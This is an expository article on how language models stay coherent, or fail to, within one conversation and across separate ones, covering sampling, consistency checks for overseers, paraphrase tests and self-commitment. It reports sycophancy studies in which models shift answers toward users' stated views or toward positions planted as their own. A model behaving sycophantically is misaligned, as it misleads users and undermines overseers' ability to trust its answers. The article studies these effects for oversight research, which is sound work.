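# Coherence within one context and across separate contexts in language models

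## How a model answers from its context, and what consistency checks are for

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers are coherent if they could all be right at once. A model can be coherent within one conversation but not across several, answering a question in one chat and contradicting that answer in another, even though the model itself hasn't changed. This matters mainly to people who can't look up the right answer, because whether the answers agree is one of the few things they can still check.

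### From context to answer

Nearly all current language models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units linked by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance when it makes a mistake on an example. What the model learns in training is stored in the weights, which stay fixed afterward. A conversation does not change them, even if it is long and the user corrects the model many times.

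The context is all the text the model has available when it produces an answer, and it varies from one use to the next. In a chatbot, the context usually starts with the developer's instructions, which the user may never see. The rest consists of the user's messages, any documents the user attaches, and the model's earlier replies. The context has a maximum length, and text beyond that limit does not affect the answer.

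From the context the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning these scores, written $z$ here, into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a question calls for a yes or a no, and the scores are 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", with every other token scoring far lower. "Yes" then has probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, about 0.73, and "No" about 0.27. The model outputs only this distribution. A sampling function, which *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats as a separate component with its own source of random numbers, then picks one token according to these probabilities. That token is added to the context, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

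So an answer is a random draw. Someone who puts this yes-or-no question to the model in two new chats will get two different answers about 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), and neither answer is more truly the model's than the other. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A high value makes the probabilities more even, a low value favours the most likely token, and a value of 0 always produces that token, as *AutoAssumption* (2026) explains.

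Each token a model generates joins its context, so the model's own words affect what it produces next, just as a user's words do. Developers use this in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The effect also occurs when nobody intends it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found that a model's yes or no to one question shifts its answer to a different question about the same thing, though the conversation contains no instruction to make the two answers agree.

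### What two sessions have in common

When the user closes the chat and opens another, the weights stay the same, and usually so do the developer's instructions, but the text of the first chat is gone. A fresh context is a new session that contains the question but none of the earlier questions or answers. Because the model has no record of its earlier answer, it has to generate one again from the new text, and the two answers may not match.

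Users often expect a model to remember earlier sessions. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) collects cases in which people referred to an earlier session as if the assistant could consult it. One assistant corrected the user with the reply "Each interaction with me is stateless". In another case, a user explained that a laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics, and the assistant offered to continue that conversation even though it had no record of it.

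Many products now have memory features, which carry information between sessions without changing the model's weights. Software around the model saves notes from past sessions and pastes some of them into the context of a new one. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) prints a template of this kind for a counselling chatbot, with one slot for the recent conversation and another for stored memories. The software fills both with ordinary text. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface, web access and other components. Memory is part of the system, so someone testing a model in a "new" chat with memory switched on may find that the context already contains the answer they wanted to keep out of it.

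Developers often keep training a model after release, so two chats held months apart under the same product name may not even use the same weights. A clean comparison needs the same weights and two contexts that the tester controls.

### Coherent answers and correct answers

Researchers use "consistency" to mean many different things. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature from 2019 on and found no agreed definition of the term, and some definitions that conflict. Two narrow senses are enough for most of what we can conclude from comparing answers.

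The first is logical. A statement is true exactly when its negation is false. If a model answers "true" to both "The treaty was in force in 1950" and "The treaty was not in force in 1950", or "false" to both, one of its answers is wrong.

The second concerns probabilities, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple example. Exactly one of two things, A and B, will happen. A forecaster puts A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, which sum to 1.1 instead of 1. This is a real fault because a forecaster who treats these numbers as fair prices will accept a certain loss. The forecaster should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if A happens, and 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1 if B happens. Together the tickets cost 1.10 and return exactly 1 whichever happens. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss like this is called a Dutch book. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti,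 a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) bases its tests on this theorem.

None of this has much to do with being right. A model that calls the treaty in force, and denies that it was not, is perfectly coherent even if no such treaty ever existed. Andrews and Sarkar offer the case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by precisely 150%. No bettor can build a Dutch book against those forecasts, since they fit together without a gap, and they are absurd. At the other extreme, Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, point out that a model which answers 0.5 to every claim will always be consistent between a claim and its opposite. It will also never tell anyone anything. (Even this trick has limits: with three outcomes, of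 which exactly one must happen, three answers of 0.5 sum to 1.5.)

Incoherence, by contrast, does indicate error. The forecaster who gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5 could lower both by 0.05, so that they sum to 1. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The change reduces the total score from 0.41 to 0.405 if A happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if B happens. The improvement is tiny, but it occurs in either case, and finding it required no knowledge of A or B.

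### Looking for contradictions when nobody can check the answers

That last feature makes coherence attractive for oversight. An overseer is a person or system that must judge a model's answers without knowing the right ones. This situation is already common. Nobody can grade a forecast before the event, and a person who consults a model because it can answer questions on a subject better than they can is poorly placed to grade those answers.

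Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a way to test such answers. The overseer may not know the right answers but often knows how they must relate. In one of their examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the cup without doing so. An overseer can check this without knowing anything about Argentina's squad. In general, the overseer starts with a relation among questions that a human can verify, works out how the correct answers must then relate, and searches for questions where the model's answers break that relation. This works even on systems far more capable than their examiners. Fluri and colleagues found that a superhuman chess engine gave very different evaluations to a position and its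 mirror image, which a novice can see are equivalent.

The method also works on questions that won't be resolved for years. Andrews and Sarkar collected forecasts of one-day stock returns on days two, five and ten years after dates in late 2025, and could measure their incoherence immediately.

A failed check shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Passing is weaker evidence, since the forecaster with the 150% stock prices passes every time. An overseer who takes coherence as a sign of reliability also assumes that models which are right more often contradict themselves less. Andrews and Sarkar found some support for this assumption when they compared fifteen models, asking each question in its own session. The models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate. But this correlation across models doesn't establish how strongly coherence indicates that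 any particular answer is correct.

Random sampling alone can also cause contradictions. Fluri and colleagues note that averaging over repeated answers reduces these, and add that nobody should rely on a model for high-stakes decisions if chance often makes it contradict itself. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness but does not make a model coherent. A question and its negation give the model different contexts, and the procedure for choosing a token does not force the two answers to be consistent. Imel and Qi tested three small open models on pairs of claims such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue", where one of the two had to be true. They presented each claim in a separate request, with the other numbers in the second request mirrored to match. In all three models, the answers failed to sum to 1 at temperature 0.

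Anyone who runs a consistency check therefore has to decide whether to ask each question in its own session or ask them all one after another in a single chat. Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions in their main experiment, because that is how questions from different users reach a deployed model. A single chat is closer to how one curious user might ask them.

Filbry and colleagues asked models related questions both in one chat and in separate chats. In one chat, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely China was to blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 1, 2026, and it answered 35%. In a separate chat, they asked how likely China was *not* to do so, and it answered 88%. The two probabilities add up to 123% instead of 100%. For the 2028 US presidential election, the model gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning and a candidate who is not a Democrat 55%. The temperature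 was 0.7, so random sampling may account for part of these gaps. The test set had thirty scenarios, which covered negations, rising thresholds and rewordings of the same event. When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half of the scenarios.

Then they put the related questions into one chat, leaving each earlier question and answer in the context. On the same scenarios, Gemini's contradiction rate fell to 10%. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, contradicted itself in one of thirty scenarios.

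Both arrangements used the same weights and the same events, and differed only in the text in the model's context. An overseer who asks about Taiwan twice in one chat will most likely get coherent forecasts, while one who asks in two separate chats may well get incoherent ones. Which overseer has learned something about whether to trust the 35%?

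## The two forms of coherence defined and told apart

The definitions of the two forms differ only in what the context contains when the model produces its second answer, which is also the difference between the cases of the two overseers who asked about Taiwan.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two questions and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the model's answers. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model answers $y$ when its context contains $x$. (The developer's instructions stay the same throughout, so the notation leaves them out.) In a single chat the answers arise as follows, where $\sim$ means "is a random draw from":

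$$y_1 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_1), \qquad y_2 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_1, y_1, x_2)$$

In two fresh contexts the draws are independent, and the second answer depends only on the second question:

$$y_1 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_1), \qquad y_2 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_2)$$

Within-context coherence is agreement between answers from one chat. Across-context coherence is agreement between answers from separate fresh contexts.

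"Agreement" needs a rule, because it doesn't always mean giving the same answer. A claim and its negation call for opposite ones. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the rule as a function $\phi$ of both questions and both answers, which can equal 0 when the answers fit together and −1 when they contradict each other. Across-context coherence is then the average of $\phi$ over independent draws:

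$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_1),\; y_2 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_2)}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

A score of 0 means the model never contradicts itself on these questions. The within-context score uses the same $\phi$ but draws $y_2$ from the single-chat distribution. Pres and colleagues define only the across-context version, because they care about failures that can't be seen in any single conversation. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward the user's opinions. Each user may see a coherent conversation, and the problem appears only when someone compares conversations with users who disagree.

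An older name for across-context coherence is "cross-context consistency". Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) used this term in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* for an experiment with number sequences. They asked a model to continue a sequence such as 7, 11, 15 in one context, and to identify the rule that had generated it in another. The rule $4x+3$ gives 19 as the next number, but another rule on the list they supplied gives a second 15, so both continuations and both rules are acceptable. A model that continues with 15 and then names $4x+3$ has given two acceptable answers that are inconsistent with each other, so coherence across contexts requires more than getting each answer right.

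### Chance and systematic difference

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two wordings of one yes-or-no question. In fresh contexts the model answers "yes" to one wording with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.6. Separate answers disagree when one is "yes" and the other "no", which has probability

$$0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.46$$

Now a tester asks both in one chat, and the second answer repeats the first 98% of the time, whatever the first was. The answers would disagree 2% of the time even if the first were a coin flip, so we can't infer the 0.7 from the disagreement rate. Asking both in one chat also raises the probability that the second answer is "yes" from 0.6 to $0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.692$.

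It is tempting to read the 46% as a measure of how much the wording matters. But suppose both wordings get "yes" with probability 0.7, so that the wording makes no difference at all. Separate answers still disagree $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$, or 42%, of the time. A little algebra shows where the disagreement comes from. If the two probabilities of "yes" are $p$ and $q$, then

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \underbrace{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{wording}}$$

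The chance part is sampling disagreement, which arises because each answer is a random draw. It equals the rate at which repeated answers to the same wording differ, averaged over the two wordings. The gap $p-q$ is the systematic difference, which remains however many answers the tester collects. When $p=0.7$ and $q=0.6$, the sum is 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.01, so the difference in wording accounts for 1 of the 46 percentage points of disagreement. When $p=0.99$ and $q=0.01$, it accounts for 96 of 98.

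A single pair of answers can't separate the two parts. The tester has to ask each wording many times in fresh contexts and compare the averages. In this example, a gap of 0.1 reaches two standard errors only with about 180 answers per wording. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used 16 in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. For each of 1,500 facts, they sampled answers to two paraphrases and took the share of samples that agreed as the model's confidence. The two confidences differed by 0.163 on average. Two wordings with the same true rate of 0.7 would give estimates about 0.13 apart by chance, so this across-context measurement doesn't by itself show a large effect of wording. Matta and colleagues attribute the gap to independent sampling for each prompt.

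Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, ran a cleaner comparison, also across contexts. Four models answered each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, the rates on the factual question benchmark TruthfulQA were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeats. By the identity above, the difference of 10.6 points is the average squared gap between wordings, which corresponds to a typical gap of about a third in the probability of a correct answer, far too large to be due to chance.

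Chance sometimes affects responses more than the wording of the prompt does. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each. The version of the prompt explained 4% of the variance in how many ideas a response contained, while variation between responses from the same model to the same prompt accounted for 34%. With only one response per prompt, the differences between prompts would have been mostly noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) notes that, with random sampling, its estimate of the variance due to wording is an upper bound, because it includes some of the chance variation.

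Stated probabilities tend to vary less than yes-or-no answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B for the same stock forecasts in five independent sessions, and 95% of the numbers were identical all five times. Averaging therefore removed little of the incoherence, which was mostly systematic. They measure incoherence by arbitrage profit, the amount a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. In one set of forecasts, the model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges of returns and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The two separate probabilities add up to 0.0334 less than the combined one, and a bettor who splits the stake equally over the three bets is guaranteed a third of that difference, about 0.011. This is also the most that any answer would need to change to make the set coherent.

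Repeated sampling is still needed because setting the temperature to 0 makes a model give its likelier answer every time, which hides the probabilities. If the reply is one word, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 for "yes" both produce "yes", despite a gap of 0.1, while 0.51 and 0.49 produce opposite answers, despite a gap of only 0.02. In practice, some randomness also remains at this setting, because the hardware runs many calculations in parallel and their order can affect rounding. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs at temperature 0 switched between right and wrong in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

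### Measures that resemble coherence

Pres and colleagues use "self-consistency" to mean agreement across different prompts, but the term often refers to a technique introduced by Wang and colleagues, which samples several answers to one prompt and keeps the most common. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) credits the technique with substantial gains, but also cites work in which it backfires on hard questions. Agreement among repeated samples is relevant to across-context coherence because each sample has its own context. But all the samples use the same prompt, so $p = q$ and the systematic part is zero by construction. A model that always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other would therefore get a perfect score for agreement among samples on both wordings.

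Robustness to paraphrase is also a case of across-context coherence, one in which $\phi$ requires equal answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tested 13 models with sampling switched off. For the worst combination of model and benchmark, 47% of paraphrase sets drew conflicting responses, although rewording typically changed overall accuracy by no more than five points. The 47% isn't comparable with the 46% in the worked example, because a single differing response marks a whole set as conflicting. The test also undercounts conflicts on factual questions, because the graders recorded only whether a response was correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement.

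All such tests rely on the assumption that the paraphrases mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this equivalence a formal condition for separating the effects of wording from other sources of variation. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, human annotators confirmed it for 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, so a few percent of the apparent contradictions may be answers to different questions.

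Consistency under paraphrase is only one of the relations that coherent answers must satisfy. A model could call every rewording of "The treaty was in force in 1950" true and also call every rewording of its negation true. Filbry and colleagues therefore test rewordings of an event separately from sums and thresholds. They call the rewording test "extensionality", meaning that a probability should depend on the event and not on its description. *BeliefScope* (2026) checks claims against their negations and averages three responses to each before comparing them, which removes some of the disagreement caused by sampling.

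Calibration is separate from both forms of coherence because it compares a model's answers with the facts rather than with each other. A model is calibrated if 60% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.6 are true, and likewise for every other probability. Matta and colleagues point out that a model which reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, if 60% of the claims on a test are true, a model that always answers 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on that test. But it will also answer 0.6 when given the negation of any of those claims in a fresh context, so the two probabilities will add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

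Belief shift is a change in the answer to a fixed question after other text has accumulated in the context, and it bears on the within-context form of coherence. Measuring it means comparing $p(y_2 \mid x_2)$ with $p(y_2 \mid h, x_2)$, where $h$ is the accumulated text. In the worked example, the probability shifts from 0.6 to 0.692. When the shift is large, the answers in a chat poorly predict the model's answers in fresh contexts, though they may still agree perfectly with one another. A shift is not necessarily a fault. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) notes that earlier turns can supply missing constraints or distract the model, so it does not assume that a changed answer is a better one.

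When the accumulated text is the model's own answer to another question, the shift is self-commitment. Armstrong measures it by writing the first answer into the chat himself, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtracting:

$$\kappa = \ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}$$

Both terms are log-odds of "yes" to the second question, meaning the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no". The first term is measured after a planted "Yes" and the second after a planted "No". A model that repeats its first answer 98% of the time has $\kappa \approx 7.8$. A positive $\kappa$ means only that "yes" is more likely after a planted "Yes" than after a planted "No", which may or may not be coherent. For example, after "yes" to "Is chess a sport?", the coherent answer to "Is chess mainly a hobby?" may well be "no".

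### When two contexts may rightly differ

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish a model, meaning a set of weights, from an instance, meaning the weights together with the text in one context. In their account, two instances can disagree without the model contradicting itself, just as a doctor can change a diagnosis after a blood test without contradicting herself. We want evidence to change what a model concludes, so instances with different evidence should sometimes disagree.

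Contexts that contain different evidence can still be checked for consistency. Matta and colleagues require that all of a model's probabilities, including those that depend on extra information, come from a single underlying distribution. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of kidney disease in a context where a test was positive, 20% in one where it was negative, and 60% in one where the patient has yet to take it. These answers are incoherent because the probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result, so it has to lie between 20% and 50%. A difference between contexts is legitimate when one coherent set of beliefs, updated on what each context contains, could produce both answers.

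The criterion can be hard to apply. Matta and colleagues compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, after supplying the correct answer to the first. In 31% of cases the model was less confident about the easier, one-step question, which they count as a violation. Some of these cases may be legitimate updating. For example, a model asked where a film's director was born might confidently assume the wrong director, someone famous. Once the prompt names the real director, who is obscure, the model has good reason to be less sure of the birthplace. With 16 samples per question, some of the 31% will also be due to chance.

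Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their stock questions, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and found that some notes raised incoherence by as much as an order of magnitude. One of the most damaging notes said the user had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. All fourteen questions about a stock came with the same note, each in its own session. If the note had carried real information, it would have changed the answers without making them less coherent, since no hunch can make both an event and its complement more likely. The added incoherence therefore counts against the model whether or not the note was relevant.

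A similar test applies to users' preferences and backgrounds. Pres and colleagues allow answers to differ between users whose stated values call for different behavior, as long as users with the same values get answers with the same substance. They say the user should supply these values, and the system should not infer them from protected attributes such as race. When a user's background has no bearing on a question, they want the distribution of answers to stay the same. For example, two users may get different advice on how to spend a weekend, but both should get the same boiling point for water.

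**An assigned role** can make even sampling disagreement legitimate. Armstrong's main prompt tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. If 70% of adults consider chess a sport, a model that follows this instruction perfectly says "yes" in 70% of fresh contexts, and two such contexts disagree 42% of the time, because each stands for a different person. Within one chat there is only one respondent, whose answers should fit together as well as a real person's do. Even a systematic difference between answers to two wordings may be faithful to the role, if real respondents react to the wording in the same way. Armstrong also ran the questions with a helpful-assistant prompt, which does not justify these differences.

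Differing answers are also harmless when a question has many good ones. Two lists of uses for a plastic bottle can have nothing in common without contradicting each other, and Novikova and colleagues note that lower consistency can even help with brainstorming. Bartsch and colleagues told models to choose at random when several rules fitted a sequence. Under that instruction, a mismatch between the rule and the continuation would have been acceptable, but the instruction had little effect on how often the two matched across contexts.

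**Several questions in one prompt** fall under the within-context form, with a twist. The model has all the questions before it answers any of them:

$$y_1 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_1, x_2), \qquad y_2 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_1, x_2, y_1)$$

When a model receives two questions together, the second can influence its answer to the first, which is impossible when the questions arrive one at a time. Some experiments combine the two forms of coherence. In one experiment, Andrews and Sarkar put each event and its complement into the same query but sent the seven pairs to separate sessions. The arbitrage profit over all fourteen events reflects within-context coherence inside each pair and across-context coherence between pairs.

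**Reasoning text** raises the question of what counts as the answer. Call the reasoning $r$ and the answer after it $a$. Whether the answer follows from the reasoning is a matter of within-context coherence. For comparisons across contexts, the reasoning is one more random step on the way to the answer, and the relevant probability averages over it:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

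Two sessions that start from the same question and reason to opposite answers disagree by chance. This counts as incoherence because neither had evidence that the other lacked. Chance differences in reasoning also affect how a tester should average estimates. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variance in the estimates for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Averaging 25 estimates that follow the same piece of reasoning doesn't reduce that half, so the average retains about 52% of the variance of a single estimate, compared with 4% when each estimate follows fresh reasoning.

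If a product remembers earlier chats, two chats may not be separate contexts. Suppose a saved note in the new chat records that the assistant put the chance of a blockade at 35%. If the model now gives a 65% chance of no blockade, the two answers agree, but the second could draw on the first, so this is within-context coherence even though the user sees two chats. If the note records only that the user lives in Taipei, the earlier answer is absent and the comparison is still across contexts. But the contexts contain different information, so the tester has to check whether the difference bears on the question. Here it doesn't, because living in Taipei gives the model no reason to change its 35% estimate.

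## How text already in a conversation shapes later answers

Suppose a model puts the chance of a blockade at 35% and then, in the same context, puts the chance of no blockade at 65%. The two answers may add up to 100% because both reflect an estimate the model would give again in any chat, or because the model sampled the first number at random and subtracted it from 100% to get the second. The answers look the same in both cases, so experimenters change the earlier text and measure the effect on the later answer.

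### A planted yes or no

Armstrong changes as little text as possible. He uses 120 things in four groups of 30: activities, foods, animals, and social groups such as politicians or nurses. Each group has six yes-or-no questions that apply to all its members. For chess, a model answers questions that include whether it is a sport, a game, or physically demanding. Taking every pair of different questions about the same thing in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per thing and 3,600 in total.

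For each pair of questions, he inserts "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first and then asks the second. The two versions of the conversation differ in only one token, so any difference in the model's second answer must come from that token. He tests 22 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The resulting difference in log-odds is the self-commitment measure $\kappa$, which he calls the coupling of the two questions. Suppose the second answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 after a planted "Yes" and 0.75 after a planted "No". The odds are 9 and 3, so $\kappa = \ln 9 - \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A coupling of this size would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.75, but 0.99 only to 0.997. This matters because the 19 models with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation) were at least 99% sure of their standalone answer in about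 two thirds of the pairs.

Even so, in 21 of the 22 models, switching the planted answer changed the probability of "yes" by between 0.06 and 0.22 on average. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, at 0.71. The direction of the effect varied much more than its size:

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Average change in probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 0.71 |
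| Mistral-7B, before instruction tuning | 93% | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, after instruction tuning | 48% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36% | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 0.17 |

In 15 of the 22 models, a planted "Yes" made a second "yes" less likely for most pairs.

Negative coupling, where agreeing with one statement makes a model less likely to agree with another, is sometimes coherent. For example, calling chess a sport can reasonably make a model less likely to call it a hobby. But it would be odd if calling most politicians honest made a model less likely to call them trustworthy. Armstrong did not score the pairs for logic, but his results are hard to explain if coupling simply follows logic. In Qwen3-0.6B the coupling was positive for every pair, so calling a food a fruit made the model more likely to call it a vegetable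 too. Coupling also changed with the instruction, although the instruction does not change how honesty and trustworthiness are related. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of positive pairs rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong replaced the instruction to answer as a survey respondent with one to answer as a helpful assistant.

### One direction inside the model

As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, a vector, which every layer of the network updates. Armstrong takes the vector at the planted answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No", and subtracts:

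$$d_q = h(\text{Yes}; q) - h(\text{No}; q)$$

The result is the commitment direction of question $q$. It depends only on the first question, because the second has not yet appeared.

The more closely the directions of two questions align, the more positive their coupling tends to be. On held-out items, the rank correlation between alignment and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. It was still 0.27 to 0.68 after controlling for how similar the questions were in wording and in the model's state before answering. So coupling is related to what the questions are about and isn't noise.

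Averaging these directions over many questions gives a single direction shared across topics. Armstrong removed it by setting each vector's component along that direction to its average value on ordinary text, in a band of middle and later layers. This left between −3% and 15% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models, while removing a random direction in the same layers left 75% to 106%. Nearly the whole effect therefore depends on a signal that varies little with the topic of the first question.

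The models may still be using what the first answer meant. The first question is still in the context, so even a perfect reasoner would need to know only whether the answer was yes or no. Armstrong ran a test that gives better evidence, adding a fixed push along the shared direction and recording how the second answer moved. The push made "yes" more likely for some second questions and less likely for others. A second question's response to the push after some first questions also predicted its coupling with a different first question, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.71. To that extent, the effect depends on the second question regardless of the first, unlike an inference from one answer to another. But the correlations are modest in many models, so some of the effect may be specific to particular pairs of questions.

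Instruction tuning reduced the share of pairs with positive coupling in all three models that Armstrong tested before and after this training, from 63% to 44%, from 74% to 52% and from 93% to 48%. The coupling also depends on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and it is spread across more of them in larger models. Ten heads carry all of the coupling in the smallest models, but the top ten carry only 28% to 40% in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

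Removing the direction also made Gemma-2-27B far worse at predicting ordinary text, although leaving the first token of the context untouched avoided most of the damage. With that precaution, 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models gave the same yes-or-no answer as before to at least 90% of questions asked on their own. Of the other three, Qwen3-4B kept only 66% of its answers and Qwen3-1.7B only 60%. The direction evidently contributes to answers even when there is no earlier text, so removing it does not reliably recover what a model would have said in a fresh context.

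### Answers the model gave itself

Armstrong inserted his models' first answers, and he notes that answers a model generates itself may work differently. Huang and Zhang (2026) come closer to normal use in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which tests eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sampled 21 answers to each of 240 short moral cases, which a model has to judge "wrong" or "acceptable". Then they replayed a conversation that already contained an answer and asked the same question again.

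The baseline is how often a second answer would switch if it ignored the first. Suppose a model judges an action wrong in 80% of fresh draws, but the replayed conversation contains the minority answer, "acceptable". The baseline rate of switching to "wrong" is then 80%. When the conversation contained only a minority verdict, the models switched at 53% of the baseline rate, or about 42% of the time in this example. When a written rationale preceded the verdict, they switched at 37% to 40% of the baseline rate, or about 31% in the example. Replaying an actual minority answer from the same model reduced switching about as much as the rationale did.

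This shows that asking twice in one chat makes a model look more decided than it is. It doesn't show that linked answers fit together, because the model is only repeating one answer. Even a poor rationale can protect an answer. When a user pushed back, a real argument gave a small amount of extra protection, and filler text that only claimed careful thought gave much of the same benefit. On arithmetic problems, a planted derivation could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one.

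A model's later answers can also depend on who is said to have given an earlier one. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale, then presented each dilemma again with a note stating a position the model had not favoured. The note attributed this position to the model itself, the user, or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position over its original one in 91% of cases when the note called it the model's own previous answer, compared with 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The effect was much weaker in the newer models, where the rate for a position described as the model's own was between 12% and 42%.

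Wang and Koch then added an argument for the original position. Seven of the eight models still kept between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted. Wang and Koch interpreted this as path dependence, in which a model defends a view because it committed to it a round earlier. But they made the challenge in a separate request that repeated the note with the planted position and did not include the earlier round. They also used only cases where the note had already worked once. The models may therefore have kept these positions because of the note, not because of an earlier commitment.

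### Repeated wording

A simpler process could account for some of this. Language models tend to raise the probability of words that have already appeared in the context, relevant or not, a tendency known as contextual entrainment. After "Paris is part of France", a model asked which country Tokyo is in becomes more likely to produce "France". Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement from single tokens to sentences and tested 26 models. For a sentence $c$ placed before a question $q$, they compute

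$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|}\Big[\log \pi(c \mid c, q) - \log \pi(c \mid q)\Big]$$

where $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $\pi$ is the probability of producing that sentence as the reply. In six models that they examined closely, the average was 2.02 on questions of fact. In other words, the typical token of the sentence became about seven and a half times as likely.

False sentences also have this effect, and they make the answers less accurate. The six models answered 74.1% of the factual questions correctly with no added context, 55.9% after a true but irrelevant sentence, and 46.5% after a false sentence about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France".

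Liu and Chu also fed each model its own earlier response to the same question. Average accuracy was 69.8%, closer to the no-context level than the averages for the other two sentences. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B was an outlier, falling from 80.8% to 53.2% when given its own answer. Liu and Chu counted a reply as correct only if it contained the correct answer as a string of text, so a reply that merely acknowledged the statement would have been marked wrong.

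On opinion questions from the World Values Survey, the models' own answers held them in place more firmly than other text did. Where a model's fresh answer had been on the supporting side, it stayed there in 94.4% of cases after the model saw that answer again. Where the fresh answer had been opposed, the figure was 79.1%. It dropped to 54.9% when the context contained a supporting statement about some other survey question. (Liu and Chu assigned each answer to a side by its similarity to two reference statements, so a few of these reversals may be classification errors.)

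Entrainment probably contributes to the agreement inside conversations, but it can't by itself explain Armstrong's results. If a model only copied, a planted "Yes" would always make "yes" more likely, and every coupling would be positive. Armstrong found this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, which fits Liu and Chu's finding that entrainment on opinion statements weakens somewhat as models grow. But in most of Armstrong's models, something else outweighed copying for the majority of pairs.

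The two effects have a similar basis in the network. Liu and Chu found that switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads cut entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01. Nobody has checked whether these heads also produce self-commitment.

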